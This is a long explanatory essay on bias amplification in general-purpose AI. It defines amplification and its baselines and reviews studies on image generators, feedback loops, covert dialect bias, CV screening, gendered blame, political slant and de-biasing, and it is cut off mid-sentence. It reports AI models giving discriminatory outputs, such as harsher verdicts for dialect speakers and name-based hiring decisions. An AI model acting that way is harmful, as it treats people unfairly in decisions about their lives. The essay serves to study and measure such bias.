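# Bias amplification as a malfunction risk of general-purpose AI

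## What the Report claims and what "amplify" means

Bias amplification is the tendency of a machine learning system to produce outputs that are more skewed than the material it learned from. For example, if women appear in two thirds of the kitchen scenes in a collection of photographs, and software trained on that collection puts women in five sixths of kitchen scenes, the software has increased the skew. Computer scientists named the effect and defined a way to measure it in 2017, when the systems they were studying labelled photographs. Today the concern is mostly with chatbots and image generators. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025; "the Report") lists bias among the main risks of such systems because they "can amplify social and political biases".

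The Report grew out of the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom, where the governments present agreed to support a shared scientific account of the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the work. Ninety-six experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The British government provided operational support, but the experts had full discretion over the content. They recommend no policies. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the full Report in January 2025. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), narrowed the scope to emerging risks.

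The Report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning AI, such as a chatbot, that can perform a wide variety of tasks. This excludes programs that only recognise faces or only predict reoffending, although some examples in the section on bias come from such programs.

Within those limits, the experts sort the risks into three categories. Malicious use is deliberate harm through faked content, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, or biological and chemical weapons. Systemic risks come from wide deployment more than from any single model, and include lost jobs, a research gap between countries, dependence on a few companies, environmental damage, and breaches of privacy and copyright. Malfunctions occur when the system causes harm that the user didn't intend. They include three problems: unreliability, bias, and loss of control, a hypothetical future in which AI systems operate outside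 anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. For example, it is a malfunction if a recruiter asks a chatbot in good faith to rank CVs and the ranking marks down older applicants.

### The section on bias

The Report's section on bias opens with the claim about amplification. It adds that general-purpose systems frequently show biases of race, gender, culture, age, disability and political opinion, and that the results include unequal allocation of resources, reinforced stereotypes and the neglect of some groups or viewpoints. Researchers have studied gender bias the most and age bias much less. At a prominent 2023 conference on fairness in computing, papers were twice as likely to deal with race and gender as with age. The Report describes systems that lean in different political directions, and single systems whose lean changes with the language of the question. It calls the evidence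 on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once "nascent and inconclusive".

The Report treats bias as a property of a system, defining it as "systematic errors in algorithmic systems that favour certain groups or worldviews", often with unfair outcomes for some people. It defines discrimination as something that happens to people, who are treated unfairly because of attributes such as race, gender, age or religion. Calling bias an error implies that there is a right answer, but for many of these outputs nobody has agreed on one. People don't agree, for example, on what share of generated pictures of engineers should show women. The Report later says that it remains unclear how to measure bias in general, or how to tell data that reflects a legitimate difference between groups (in the prevalence of a disease, say) from data that perpetuates a bias.

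As for causes, the Report follows an AI system from the collection of its data to its use and names the biases that can enter at each stage:

- Data: a news aggregator draws mainly on sources of one ideology, and its results lean the same way.
- Labelling: annotators mark the speech of people from poorer backgrounds as unprofessional.
- Training: a classifier that learns from images of which 80% carry the label "male" may do badly at identifying women.
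- Deployment: an English-only model goes into a multilingual setting and misinterprets people who speak other languages.
- Feedback: a recommendation system gets more engagement on certain content, shows more of it, and so reinforces the original pattern.

These examples explain how a bias gets into a system, but most do not explain how it would grow. The slanted aggregator passes on the slant of its sources, and the annotators pass on their own prejudice. Only the feedback example describes a skew that grows. The section also uses "amplify" loosely. One paragraph begins with AI systems "amplifying" biases and then gives the example of image generators that "reproduce" occupational stereotypes.

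The interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024, hereafter the Interim Report), was more precise about amplification. In it, the experts worried about the tendency of advanced systems to "replicate and amplify bias present within their training data". This wording distinguishes replication from amplification and makes the bias in the training data the baseline that amplified bias exceeds. The Interim Report also defined bias more plainly. A decision might be biased if it is skewed by a protected characteristic, and it is discriminatory when the skew disadvantages people who have that characteristic. The January 2025 version replaced "skewed" with "systematic errors", added politics to the headline, and dropped the phrase about training data. Its section on bias opens with a box that defines five terms, including bias, discrimination and explainable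 AI, but not amplification.

### Amplification as a number

The missing definition is a subtraction:

amplification = share of a group in the outputs − share of that group in the baseline

The baseline is what the outputs are compared with, usually the training data. A result of zero means the system reproduces the baseline's skew. If the baseline already favours a group, a positive result for that group means the system amplifies the skew.

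If 70 of 100 training sentences about plumbers use "he" and 30 use "she", a language model that learns from them will give "he" a probability of about 0.7 when it reaches the pronoun in a new sentence. A further step, called decoding, turns the probabilities into a word. If the model samples in proportion to them, it writes "he" in about 70 sentences out of 100, and amplification is zero. If it always picks the most likely word, it writes "he" every time. The share of "he" then rises from 70% to 100%, an amplification of 30 percentage points.

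Amplification can happen without anyone intending it. For a system judged only on accuracy, always guessing "he" is the best strategy because it is right 70% of the time, while the proportional sampler is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) makes the same point with pictures of female healthcare workers who could be either doctors or nurses. If two thirds of the training labels are "nurse" and the images don't show which job each person has, the most accurate classifier labels all of them nurses, while one that samples labels about two thirds of them nurses.

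Intermediate cases are also possible, because a setting called temperature controls how strongly decoding favours the likelier word. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities, giving 0.49 and 0.09, and rescales them to sum to 1, so "he" comes out about 84% of the time. Amplification is then 14 points, with no change to the model or its training data.

Decoding does not fully explain amplification in real models. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compares the gender shares for each occupation in Dolma, an open collection of training text, with those in the outputs of OLMo, a language model trained on it. The base model, the version before any further tuning, stayed close to the proportions in the data but lowered the share of women in every occupation. Changing the decoding strategy made little difference, so something in the training itself must have caused part of the drop.

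### Where the measure comes from

The subtraction goes back to Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They trained software to label photographs with an activity and the gender of the person performing it. For each activity *o* and gender *g*, they computed a share *b*(*o*, *g*), the number of images showing that gender performing the activity divided by the number showing either gender performing it. They did this once for the training images and once for the labels the software gave to new images of the same kind. Where one gender made up more than half of the training images for an activity, they subtracted its training share from its output share. They then averaged the differences over all activities.

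In the best-known example, cooking, women were the cooks in 66% of the training images and 84% of the software's labels, an amplification of 18 points, while men fell from 33% to 16%. (The 33% and 68% in the paper's abstract are the gaps between women and men.) Cooking was an extreme case. Across 212 activities, the average amplification was 5.0 points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. The average was 7.2 points for activities in which one gender already accounted for more than 70% of the images. In a second collection of images, where the software labelled objects, the average was 3.6 points.

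The 2017 measurements came from a narrow labelling tool, so they don't show how much a current chatbot amplifies bias. Researchers still use the method of measurement, though, and an important criticism of it still applies.

In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) re-examined the original predictions for the object images. The software had labelled 75.6% of the images as containing a man, when 71.2% did. After they adjusted its cut-off score to make the overall proportion correct, amplification on the test images fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. Nearly all of the measured effect on objects had come from one badly placed cut-off, though the effect was still real, since people who used the software would have got the skewed labels.

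The 2017 formula has another fault, which shows up in images of ovens. Men appear in 56% of these images, so the formula counts ovens as skewed towards men. But men appear in about 71% of the whole collection, so ovens appear with women more often than chance would produce. When the software exaggerated that link and cut the men's share by ten points, the formula recorded a *reduction* in bias. Wang and Russakovsky's measure corrects for how common each group is overall. It also separates two errors that the older one merged: guessing the gender from the activity, and guessing the activity from the gender. These errors cause different harms and presumably need different remedies. A chatbot would make the first by writing "he" for an unnamed surgeon, and the second by suggesting surgery to a man and nursing to a woman with the same grades.

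### The choice of baseline

The plumber example took the training data as its baseline. Suppose that men hold 85% of real plumbing jobs, a figure invented for the illustration. The same outputs now get three different scores, in percentage points:

| Share of "he" in the outputs | Against the training data (70%) | Against the workforce (85%) | Against equal shares (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (proportional sampling) | 0 | −15 | +20 |
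| 84% (temperature 0.5) | +14 | −1 | +34 |
| 100% (likeliest word) | +30 | +15 | +50 |

The model in the middle row amplifies the skew in its training data, matches the trade's actual makeup almost perfectly, and is far from parity. The Interim Report's wording refers to the first column of scores, but the Report's headline could refer to any of them. A critic and a defender of the claim can therefore agree on every number for the same system and still disagree about whether it amplifies bias.

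The training data is the natural baseline for measuring how much bias the system itself added. As the survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains, this baseline does not assume that groups ought to come out equal. However, a system that faithfully copies an unfair record scores zero. Wang and Russakovsky found that COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, had close to zero amplification at almost every threshold. Yet at all realistic thresholds, the rate at which it wrongly classed people as high risk differed widely between two racial groups. The Report also notes that AI companies now share less information about their training data, and without that data an outsider cannot measure amplification against this baseline.

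Labour statistics are a popular substitute, probably in large part because they are public. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, collected 396,000 sentence completions from GPT-2, an early language model, and compared the jobs in them with US employment figures. For most occupations, GPT-2 reproduced the skew of the real workforce, and where it deviated, it moved towards equal shares. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison for generated pictures of people in 75 professions. It finds amplification, although the share of men in the pictures tracked the labour data closely, with a correlation of 0.87. Amplification is compatible with a high correlation because correlation shows whether the professions come out in the right order, from most male to least, and a system can get the order right while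 pushing many of them further towards the extremes.

Wang and Russakovsky also tested how much the baseline matters. They had a language model fill in blanks in sentences about occupations and scored the same outputs against several baselines. When the model chose the pronoun to go with a job, amplification on their measure was 0.137 relative to equal shares of "he" and "she". It was 0.037 relative to Wikipedia, part of the model's training data, with a margin of error almost as large. They found no amplification on average relative to the US workforce, but only because the model favoured "he" overall, which increased the skew in some occupations and reduced it in others, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

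The skew in newer models can run against the stereotype. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked OLMo 3, a fully open model, for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. In all but the most male-dominated jobs, the model made the worker a woman more often than the 2025 US workforce would suggest, and the gap widened with each stage of training after the first. Yet in the data for the second stage, most of the 15 occupations appear mainly in connection with men. Compared with that data, the model shifted toward women in these jobs instead of amplifying the skew toward men, and in some jobs it went past women's share of the real workforce. Carpenters and mechanics stayed overwhelmingly male. Gadhia and colleagues use the workforce as a reference point and say that it is not a target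 for models to match. Five years earlier, Kirk and colleagues asked whether language models should "reflect or correct for existing inequalities". Measuring the gap between a model and a baseline can't answer that question, and anyone who picks a baseline as the standard for a fair model is taking a side on it.

The baseline can also change. Suppose people post online the plumber sentences from the model that always writes "he", and developers collect them to train the next version. In every round, half of the new sentences come from people (70% "he") and half from the model (100% "he"). Over many rounds, the share of "he" in the training data rises from 70% towards 85%, while the model's outputs stay at 100%. Amplification measured against the latest training data therefore falls from 30 points towards 15, although the model has not improved and the data has become more skewed. Taori and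 Hashimoto, who study loops of this kind, avoid this problem by comparing every later model with the original human-made data. They also prove that if training adds a bias of at most δ in any one round, and each round brings *m* new examples from people and *k* from the model, total amplification never exceeds δ × (*m* + *k*)/*m*. This limit is 2δ when people and the model contribute equally, and 10δ when there are nine model-made examples for every human one.

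## The evidence that models are biased and that they amplify bias

Researchers have far more evidence that models are biased than that they amplify the bias in their training data. Most tests change one detail of the input, such as a name or a dialect, and compare the outputs. A difference shows bias but not amplification. Measuring amplification requires access to the training data, so most direct comparisons between a model and its data come from open models.

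### Image generators and their captions

Stable Diffusion is an image generator that learned from a public collection of captioned pictures. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the share of women in its output with the share in its training images for 62 occupations. They used four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 pictures per prompt for each job. On average, the generated pictures were 12.57 points further from an even split than the training images whose captions mentioned the job. (They left out jobs in which the majority gender flipped, so the average can't register a reversal.)

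Most of this gap came from the captions. People tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job: 68% of the female mechanics in the training data had a caption that stated their gender, against 30% of the male ones. A prompt that just says "mechanic" resembles the captions without gender words, and those go with a more male set of pictures. Women made up 25% of all the training images of engineers, but only 10% of those whose captions left gender out, and 10% of the generated engineers. Amplification shrank as Seshadri and colleagues made the comparison fairer:

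| Training images compared with the output | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All whose captions mention the job | 12.57 |
| Only those without gender words in the caption | 8.66 |
| Those with captions closest to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Closest captions, without gender words | 4.35 |

With the training captions themselves as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points, or 2.05 for captions without gender words. So Stable Diffusion mostly reproduces the skew in its data when prompted with the kind of text it was trained on.

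This explains the 12.57 points but doesn't remove them, because people do type short prompts and get pictures that show fewer women in male-dominated jobs than the training collection does. Wording also matters a lot. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women, so a single amplification figure for an image generator means little without the prompts used to measure it.

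### Models that learn from their own text

The limit that Taori and Hashimoto proved for feedback loops holds only if the model keeps receiving new human examples. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested loops without such examples on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then for five rounds on biographies generated by its latest version. After each round, the model had to pick the right profession for real people from two options, such as nurse and physician. The bias score combines the differences in each profession between the model's accuracy for men and for women.

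In one version of the experiment, each synthetic biography began with the opening words of a real one, so nearly half of the text was still written by humans. The bias score rose from 13.2 to 19.4, and the changes followed stereotypes, with the model's accuracy shifting in favour of women among nurses and men among professors. In another version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples. The score rose to 18.8 by the second round and then fell back to 13.5. By that point the model's result on a general multiple-choice exam had dropped from 42% to 25%, about what guessing would give, so the bias score probably fell more because the model had degraded than because it had become fairer.

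Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual signs of damage appear. That fits the first round of the first version, in which the bias score rose by almost three points while the exam result barely changed. But the score on a separate test, of how often the model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, ended slightly below where it started. The experiment shows that a loop can amplify bias relative to the model before the loop began. It is weak evidence about how much amplification happens in large commercial models, and Proskurina and colleagues caution that results could differ with bigger models or filtered data.

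### People who learn from a biased system

A feedback loop can also include people. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main one, 50 people glanced at groups of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers labeled groups "more sad" 65% of the time.

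Fifty new participants then did the task with the network. They gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 50% before they worked with the network to 61% in the last block of trials. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for that group of faces, so they had picked up its bias and weren't just copying. When Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with other people, the bias didn't grow at either step.

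They also found out why the network exaggerated. When they trained it on correct labels with a 3-point lean added, its own lean stayed at 3 points, but when they trained it on random labels with the same lean, it answered "more sad" every time. This is the same effect as in the plumber example, and it suggests that we should expect amplification in tasks where the data is noisy and each case offers little evidence.

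Glickman and Sharot also studied Stable Diffusion, which, unlike the face-judging network, is general-purpose AI. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it showed White men in 85% of them, while men of all races hold about 44% of such jobs in the United States. In an experiment with 100 people, participants picked which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. They chose the White man 32% of the time before seeing some of these pictures and 38% afterwards. There was no such rise in a control group that saw abstract patterns instead.

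This study measured an effect on people, which most research on bias does not do. The effect was short-term and on a laboratory question, and Glickman and Sharot say they don't know how long it lasts. The influence can also be beneficial. In a task about moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one had, although the two effects were equally large.

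### Covert bias against dialects

Perhaps the most striking evidence of racial bias in language models comes from tests that never mention race. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri et al., 2024) gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English, and measured which adjectives the models linked to the writers. Some of the tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, such as one about bad dreams that "be feelin too real" and another about bad dreams that "feel too real".

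GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 linked African Americans most strongly with positive adjectives such as "brilliant" when the prompt named the group, but the strongest adjectives were all negative, such as "lazy", when the prompt contained only African American English. This is covert bias, which appears in a system's associations or decisions while its explicit statements about the group are neutral or positive.

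The dialect also changed the models' decisions. In invented trials where a short text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When defendants were guilty of first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of those who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts with errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or non-standard spelling couldn't account for the results.

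The models' covert associations were more negative than the stereotypes that Americans reported in any of a series of surveys going back to 1933. This is amplification relative to the survey responses, but not necessarily relative to the training data, which Hofmann and colleagues didn't measure. The models could have simply reproduced bias in that data, since the web contains plenty of text that mocks the dialect, and survey respondents may be more guarded than anonymous posters.

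Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had additional training on human feedback to make it favour answers that human raters prefer. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the overt stereotypes rose from 0.2 to 1.0, while that of the covert ones stayed near −1.1. Larger models also showed less overt bias and more covert bias. A developer who tests only a model's output about named groups could therefore find that bias is falling while covert bias stays the same or grows.

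Later models have the same problem. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models on housing-related judgements. All ten linked both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin fared worst overall. The models associated each dialect with its own set of stereotypes, which is further evidence against a general penalty for non-standard English.

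Some plausible causes lie in training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews research that found African American English makes up no more than 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because filters remove it disproportionately. Reward models, the programs that score answers during human feedback training, also often give standard English higher scores. Filtering and reward scoring could each make a model more biased than the web text it learned from, though the small share of African American English in the data doesn't prove that either has.

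The way a question is posed also affects how much bias a model shows. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) finds more bias when a model rates two versions of a tweet together than when it rates tweets one at a time. "Amplifies" has another baseline here, the same model's ratings of single texts. The result matters wherever a model ranks people against each other.

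### Names on CVs

In hiring tests, the direction of a measured bias can depend on which names the researchers choose. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) studied three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can rank CVs by their similarity to a job description. They put 120 names on 554 real CVs in nine occupations. White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests, and women's names in only 11.1%. These percentages are shares of tests and don't measure the size of the advantage. When the researchers changed how they matched the names for frequency, the race favoured in most tests could change.

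Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had 14 chatbot models decide whether to call candidates for about 6,000 real US job postings. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, advanced White candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than Black candidates. An earlier field experiment with large US employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. The two gaps aren't easy to compare because GPT-3.5 advanced 91% of all candidates, so the larger gap isn't clear evidence that the model amplified human bias.

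Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Gender followed the same pattern. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women. Gao and colleagues suspect that newer training after the initial stage overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality, but they didn't test this explanation, and only one model represents the period before 2024. Whatever the cause, a model that favours Black candidates isn't reproducing the gap found among employers.

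Even when a model's errors balance out across groups, it can reject individual applicants because of their names. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant average gap on race or gender. But it advanced only the White candidate in 871 pairs and only the Black candidate in 904, so changing the name changed the decision in about 7% of pairs, slightly more often than with GPT-3.5.

Comparing groups only with each other can miss score changes that the groups share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) includes CVs without names as a control. Adding a name lowered the scores some models gave and raised the scores others gave. One model marked down the same weak CV for Black, Hispanic and White candidates alike.

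### Blame for the same misconduct

Models can also be biased in a direction that few researchers had looked for. In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,298 scenarios in which someone confesses to bad behaviour, such as reading a partner's messages or taking credit for a colleague's work, and asks for advice. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered two versions of each scenario, one starting "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman".

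All ten models were harsher on men. In conflicts between partners, they put the full blame on the man 23 percentage points more often than on the woman, on average. GPT-5.4 assigned full blame in 90% of cases for men and 68% for women. The models also gave men more condemnation and instructions, and women more empathy. Another AI model scored the answers, which might have been a weakness, but a different scoring model found differences in the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons, and human readers mostly agreed with the scores.

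In the scenarios about partners, changing the wrongdoer from a man to a woman also changes the victim from a girlfriend to a boyfriend. The models might be judging men more harshly, judging wrongs against women more harshly, or both. The bias remains in the scenarios about public conflicts, where only the wrongdoer's gender changes, but the gap in full blame shrinks to about 6 points and the severity ratings are almost the same. The 23-point gap therefore shouldn't be read as purely a penalty for being male.

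Si and colleagues rightly call this direction unfavourable to men, but it also fits an old stereotype of men as aggressors and women as fragile. They don't compare the answers with training data, so their main result is evidence of bias but not of amplification. A smaller comparison within the Qwen family suggests that training is part of the cause. Versions tuned to follow instructions often had a larger gap in harsh wording than the base version, and larger models had larger gaps than smaller ones.

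### Political slant and its effect on opinion

According to the Report, political lean varies with the system, the language and the topic, so a result from one chatbot in English is weak evidence about another chatbot or another language. It also does not show whether users change their minds.

*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) reports experimental evidence that a chatbot with a partisan slant can shift its users' political decisions. But such an effect may not last. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI that was openly trying to persuade people moved their opinions by 12.9 points immediately after the conversation. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, 1.9 points remained. That was still more than the effect of human persuaders, which had fallen from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4.

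The figures for deliberate persuasion may overstate the effect of a slanted chatbot, because its slant usually isn't an attempt to persuade and appears only when the conversation turns to politics. But people may resist a chatbot less when it flatters the views they already hold than when it argues against them.

### From biased outputs to harm

Most of the studies above test models' outputs, not their effects on people. Hofmann and colleagues' prompts and the CV experiments, for example, did not affect any real court case or job application. Whether a biased output harms someone depends on whether an organisation uses the model for that decision, how it words the request, and whether a person checks the result. The experiments on opinion and on judgements of faces measured effects on people, but those effects were mostly small or short-lived, or nobody followed them up.

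Harm from real systems is hard to measure because outsiders rarely get access. Wilson and Caliskan noted in 2024 that no independent audits of race or gender bias existed for AI tools that screen CVs, most of which are proprietary. Courts may be able to establish more. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software nearly all of the largest US firms use, must face class-action claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Those claims have not yet been proven.

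## What reduces bias and why no method removes it

An employer whose screening software scores older applicants lower can try to reduce that bias. According to the Report, de-biasing methods change the data a system learns from, the way it trains, or its outputs. They have led to substantial improvements, but they are "not reliable", and many companies combine several because each has its limits.

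### Changing the data, the training or the outputs

The simplest change to the data is to delete information that shouldn't affect the result. A lender can remove the gender column from its records before training a model to predict who will repay. Other columns may still reveal the deleted information, as postcodes often do for race and income. The text used to train a chatbot has no such column. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about Alice, who grew up in Portugal and therefore had an easy time on a trip to South America. Deleting "Portugal" breaks the sentence, and replacing it with "a country" loses the hint that Alice went to Brazil. Language models can also guess a writer's age, location and gender from ordinary posts, so deleting explicit mentions wouldn't be enough.

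Human feedback training changes the model instead, and it has greatly reduced offensive outputs. But the reward model that scores the answers learns from the raters' choices, so it picks up their prejudices as well as their good judgement. If most raters share one party's view of immigration, answers that agree with that view score higher. The Report lists biased raters among the sources of political slant. Raters also correct only what they notice, which may be why this training improved GPT-3.5's explicit statements about African Americans but left its covert bias almost unchanged.

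Changing the outputs can be as simple as moving a cut-off, which is how Wang and Russakovsky removed nearly all the amplification from software that labelled objects in photographs. A chatbot's prose has no cut-off to move, so developers put filters between the model and the user to block certain answers. A filter that blocks more claims from one political side than from the other adds its own slant, and the Report lists content filters among the sources of political bias.

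### Instructions and internal edits in hiring

Adding an instruction to the prompt takes even less work. In earlier experiments, telling a model to ignore race and gender removed nearly all the measured bias from its decisions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether this still works when the prompt looks more like real hiring. Karvonen and Marks gave commercial models, including GPT-4o, and four open models real CVs from IT workers, with the names changed to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

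When the prompt contained nothing else, the instructions kept the gap between the open models' interview rates for Black and White candidates below about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as an actual employer might. With Meta's details, the gap in one open model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 points to 11, and the commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the experiments, average gaps reached 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, the same direction Gao and colleagues found in most recent models.

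Nobody knows exactly why the instructions stopped working. The language about diversity on Meta's page seemed a likely cause, but the gap stayed about the same after Karvonen and Marks cut those phrases. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to reason step by step before deciding, but it returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An instruction that works in one prompt may therefore fail in another, and an employer can't test every combination of company, job and wording. Reading the model's reasoning doesn't help much either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the race or gender signal changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

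Editing the models' internal representations worked much better. As a model reads, it turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction along which the model represents race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. Then, whenever the model read a CV, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the two groups:

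edited activation = activation − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

Suppose texts about one group average 3 on the race direction and texts about the other group average −1. The midpoint is 1, so the edit sets every CV's value on that direction to 1, whatever the name at the top.

In all four open models, this cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The directions came from invented scenarios but also worked on real CVs, even when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college. Deleting names from the CVs would not have removed that clue.

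The edit lowered two models' scores on a general knowledge exam by less than half a point, but the worst affected, Gemma-3 12B, lost 3.7 points. An employer who rents a commercial chatbot normally can't make the edit, because it requires access to the model's internals. Karvonen and Marks tested only two races and two genders, and most of their prompts had no detailed job description. Removing information about race and gender is also easier to justify in hiring, where it usually shouldn't affect the decision, than in some other fields. In medicine, a model that couldn't use information about sex might overlook a possible pregnancy.

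### When fairness criteria conflict

Even with a method that equalised treatment perfectly, someone would still have to decide what to equalise. Researchers have proposed many fairness criteria, which are precise conditions for treating groups equally, and some of the most natural ones contradict each other.

Suppose a test flags people as likely to reoffend in two groups of 100. In both groups, 80% of the people it flags do reoffend, and it flags 80% of those who reoffend. The groups differ only in how many people reoffend, which is 50 in group A and 20 in group B.

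| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 50 | 20 |
| True cases flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 4 |
| People who are not true cases | 50 | 80 |
| Share of those people wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

Someone in group A who would never reoffend is four times as likely to get a flag as a similar person in group B. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the general relationship in 2017:

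share wrongly flagged = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*)/*c* × *s*

Here *p* is the share of true cases in the group, *c* is the share of flags that are correct, and *s* is the share of true cases the test catches. If *c* and *s* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, wrong flags must differ too.

Any repair creates a different inequality. Suppose the designers limit wrong flags to 5% of the people in group A who aren't true cases, as in group B. If the test still catches 40 of the 50 true cases, it can make only 2.5 wrong flags on average. Then 94% of the flags in group A are correct, compared with 80% in group B, so a flag is stronger evidence against a member of group A. If the designers also keep the flags 80% correct in both groups, the test can catch only 10 of the 50 true cases in group A.

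Kleinberg and colleagues (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tests that give people a risk score instead of a flag. They considered three conditions: a given score means the same risk in both groups, true cases have the same average score in both groups, and everyone else does too. All three can hold only if the groups have equal shares of true cases or the test predicts perfectly. They can hold approximately only if one of those two things is approximately true.

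The Report cites researchers who reply that a system can meet several criteria together to a significant extent. This is mathematically possible because the criteria conflict less as the groups become more alike. If 22% of group A were true cases instead of 50%, the test would wrongly flag 5.6% of the others in A and 5% in B, a difference few people would object to. Anthis and colleagues write that real systems can't satisfy such criteria together even approximately. That seems too strong as a general claim, because the size of the conflict depends on how much the groups differ. At 50% against 20%, the conflict is still large.

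The Report also cites studies in which reducing bias lowered accuracy only slightly. This trade-off is separate from the one between fairness criteria, so a developer may be able to satisfy one criterion with little loss of accuracy and still be unable to satisfy two at once.

### Why the criteria don't fit open-ended text

Calculating the numbers in the table requires a clear decision, a later fact that shows whether it was right, and a defined group of people. A chatbot that ranks CVs may come close to meeting these requirements, but one that helps a manager write an email to an employee doesn't, because there is no agreed way to count a wrong flag in an email.

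Anthis and colleagues review the main technical definitions of fairness and conclude that no general-purpose language model can meet them across all its uses. Different uses need different treatment of the same information. A lender may want a model to ignore gender, while someone writing about sexism at work needs the model to consider it. There are too many combinations of uses, populations and sensitive attributes for anyone to check, and a correction for one can make another worse. Two models that are each fair on their own can also produce unfair results together, for example when a chatbot writes the prompts for a separate image generator.

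This argument is conceptual, not a mathematical proof, and Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how far a model could partly satisfy the criteria. They still think testing is worthwhile, and recommend tests tied to a particular use and its harms. The hiring experiments show why such tests matter, since the same models looked fair in the simple test and biased in the more realistic one.

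### Overcorrection and legitimate differences

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini found that it put people of the wrong race or gender into historical pictures. It drew women of colour as US senators in the 1800s and showed German soldiers of the Second World War with a range of ethnicities. According to the Report, a possible cause was an attempt to ensure racial diversity that failed to allow for historical prompts. Outsiders lacked the information to check how the system had produced the pictures. Such an adjustment could have been useful for prompts about engineers today, where image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes, but it would make historical pictures inaccurate.

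In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that this problem extends well beyond images. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model that never distinguishes between groups could get a perfect score on 32 of them. But a model should sometimes distinguish between groups. For instance, US law requires men but not women to register for a military draft, and a synagogue hiring a director may restrict its search to Jewish candidates.

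So Wang and colleagues wrote eight benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions the right answer treats two groups differently, and in the other half it treats them the same. Some questions are factual, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. Others depend on values, such as whether employers should make more effort to recruit a particular group. They used two scores:

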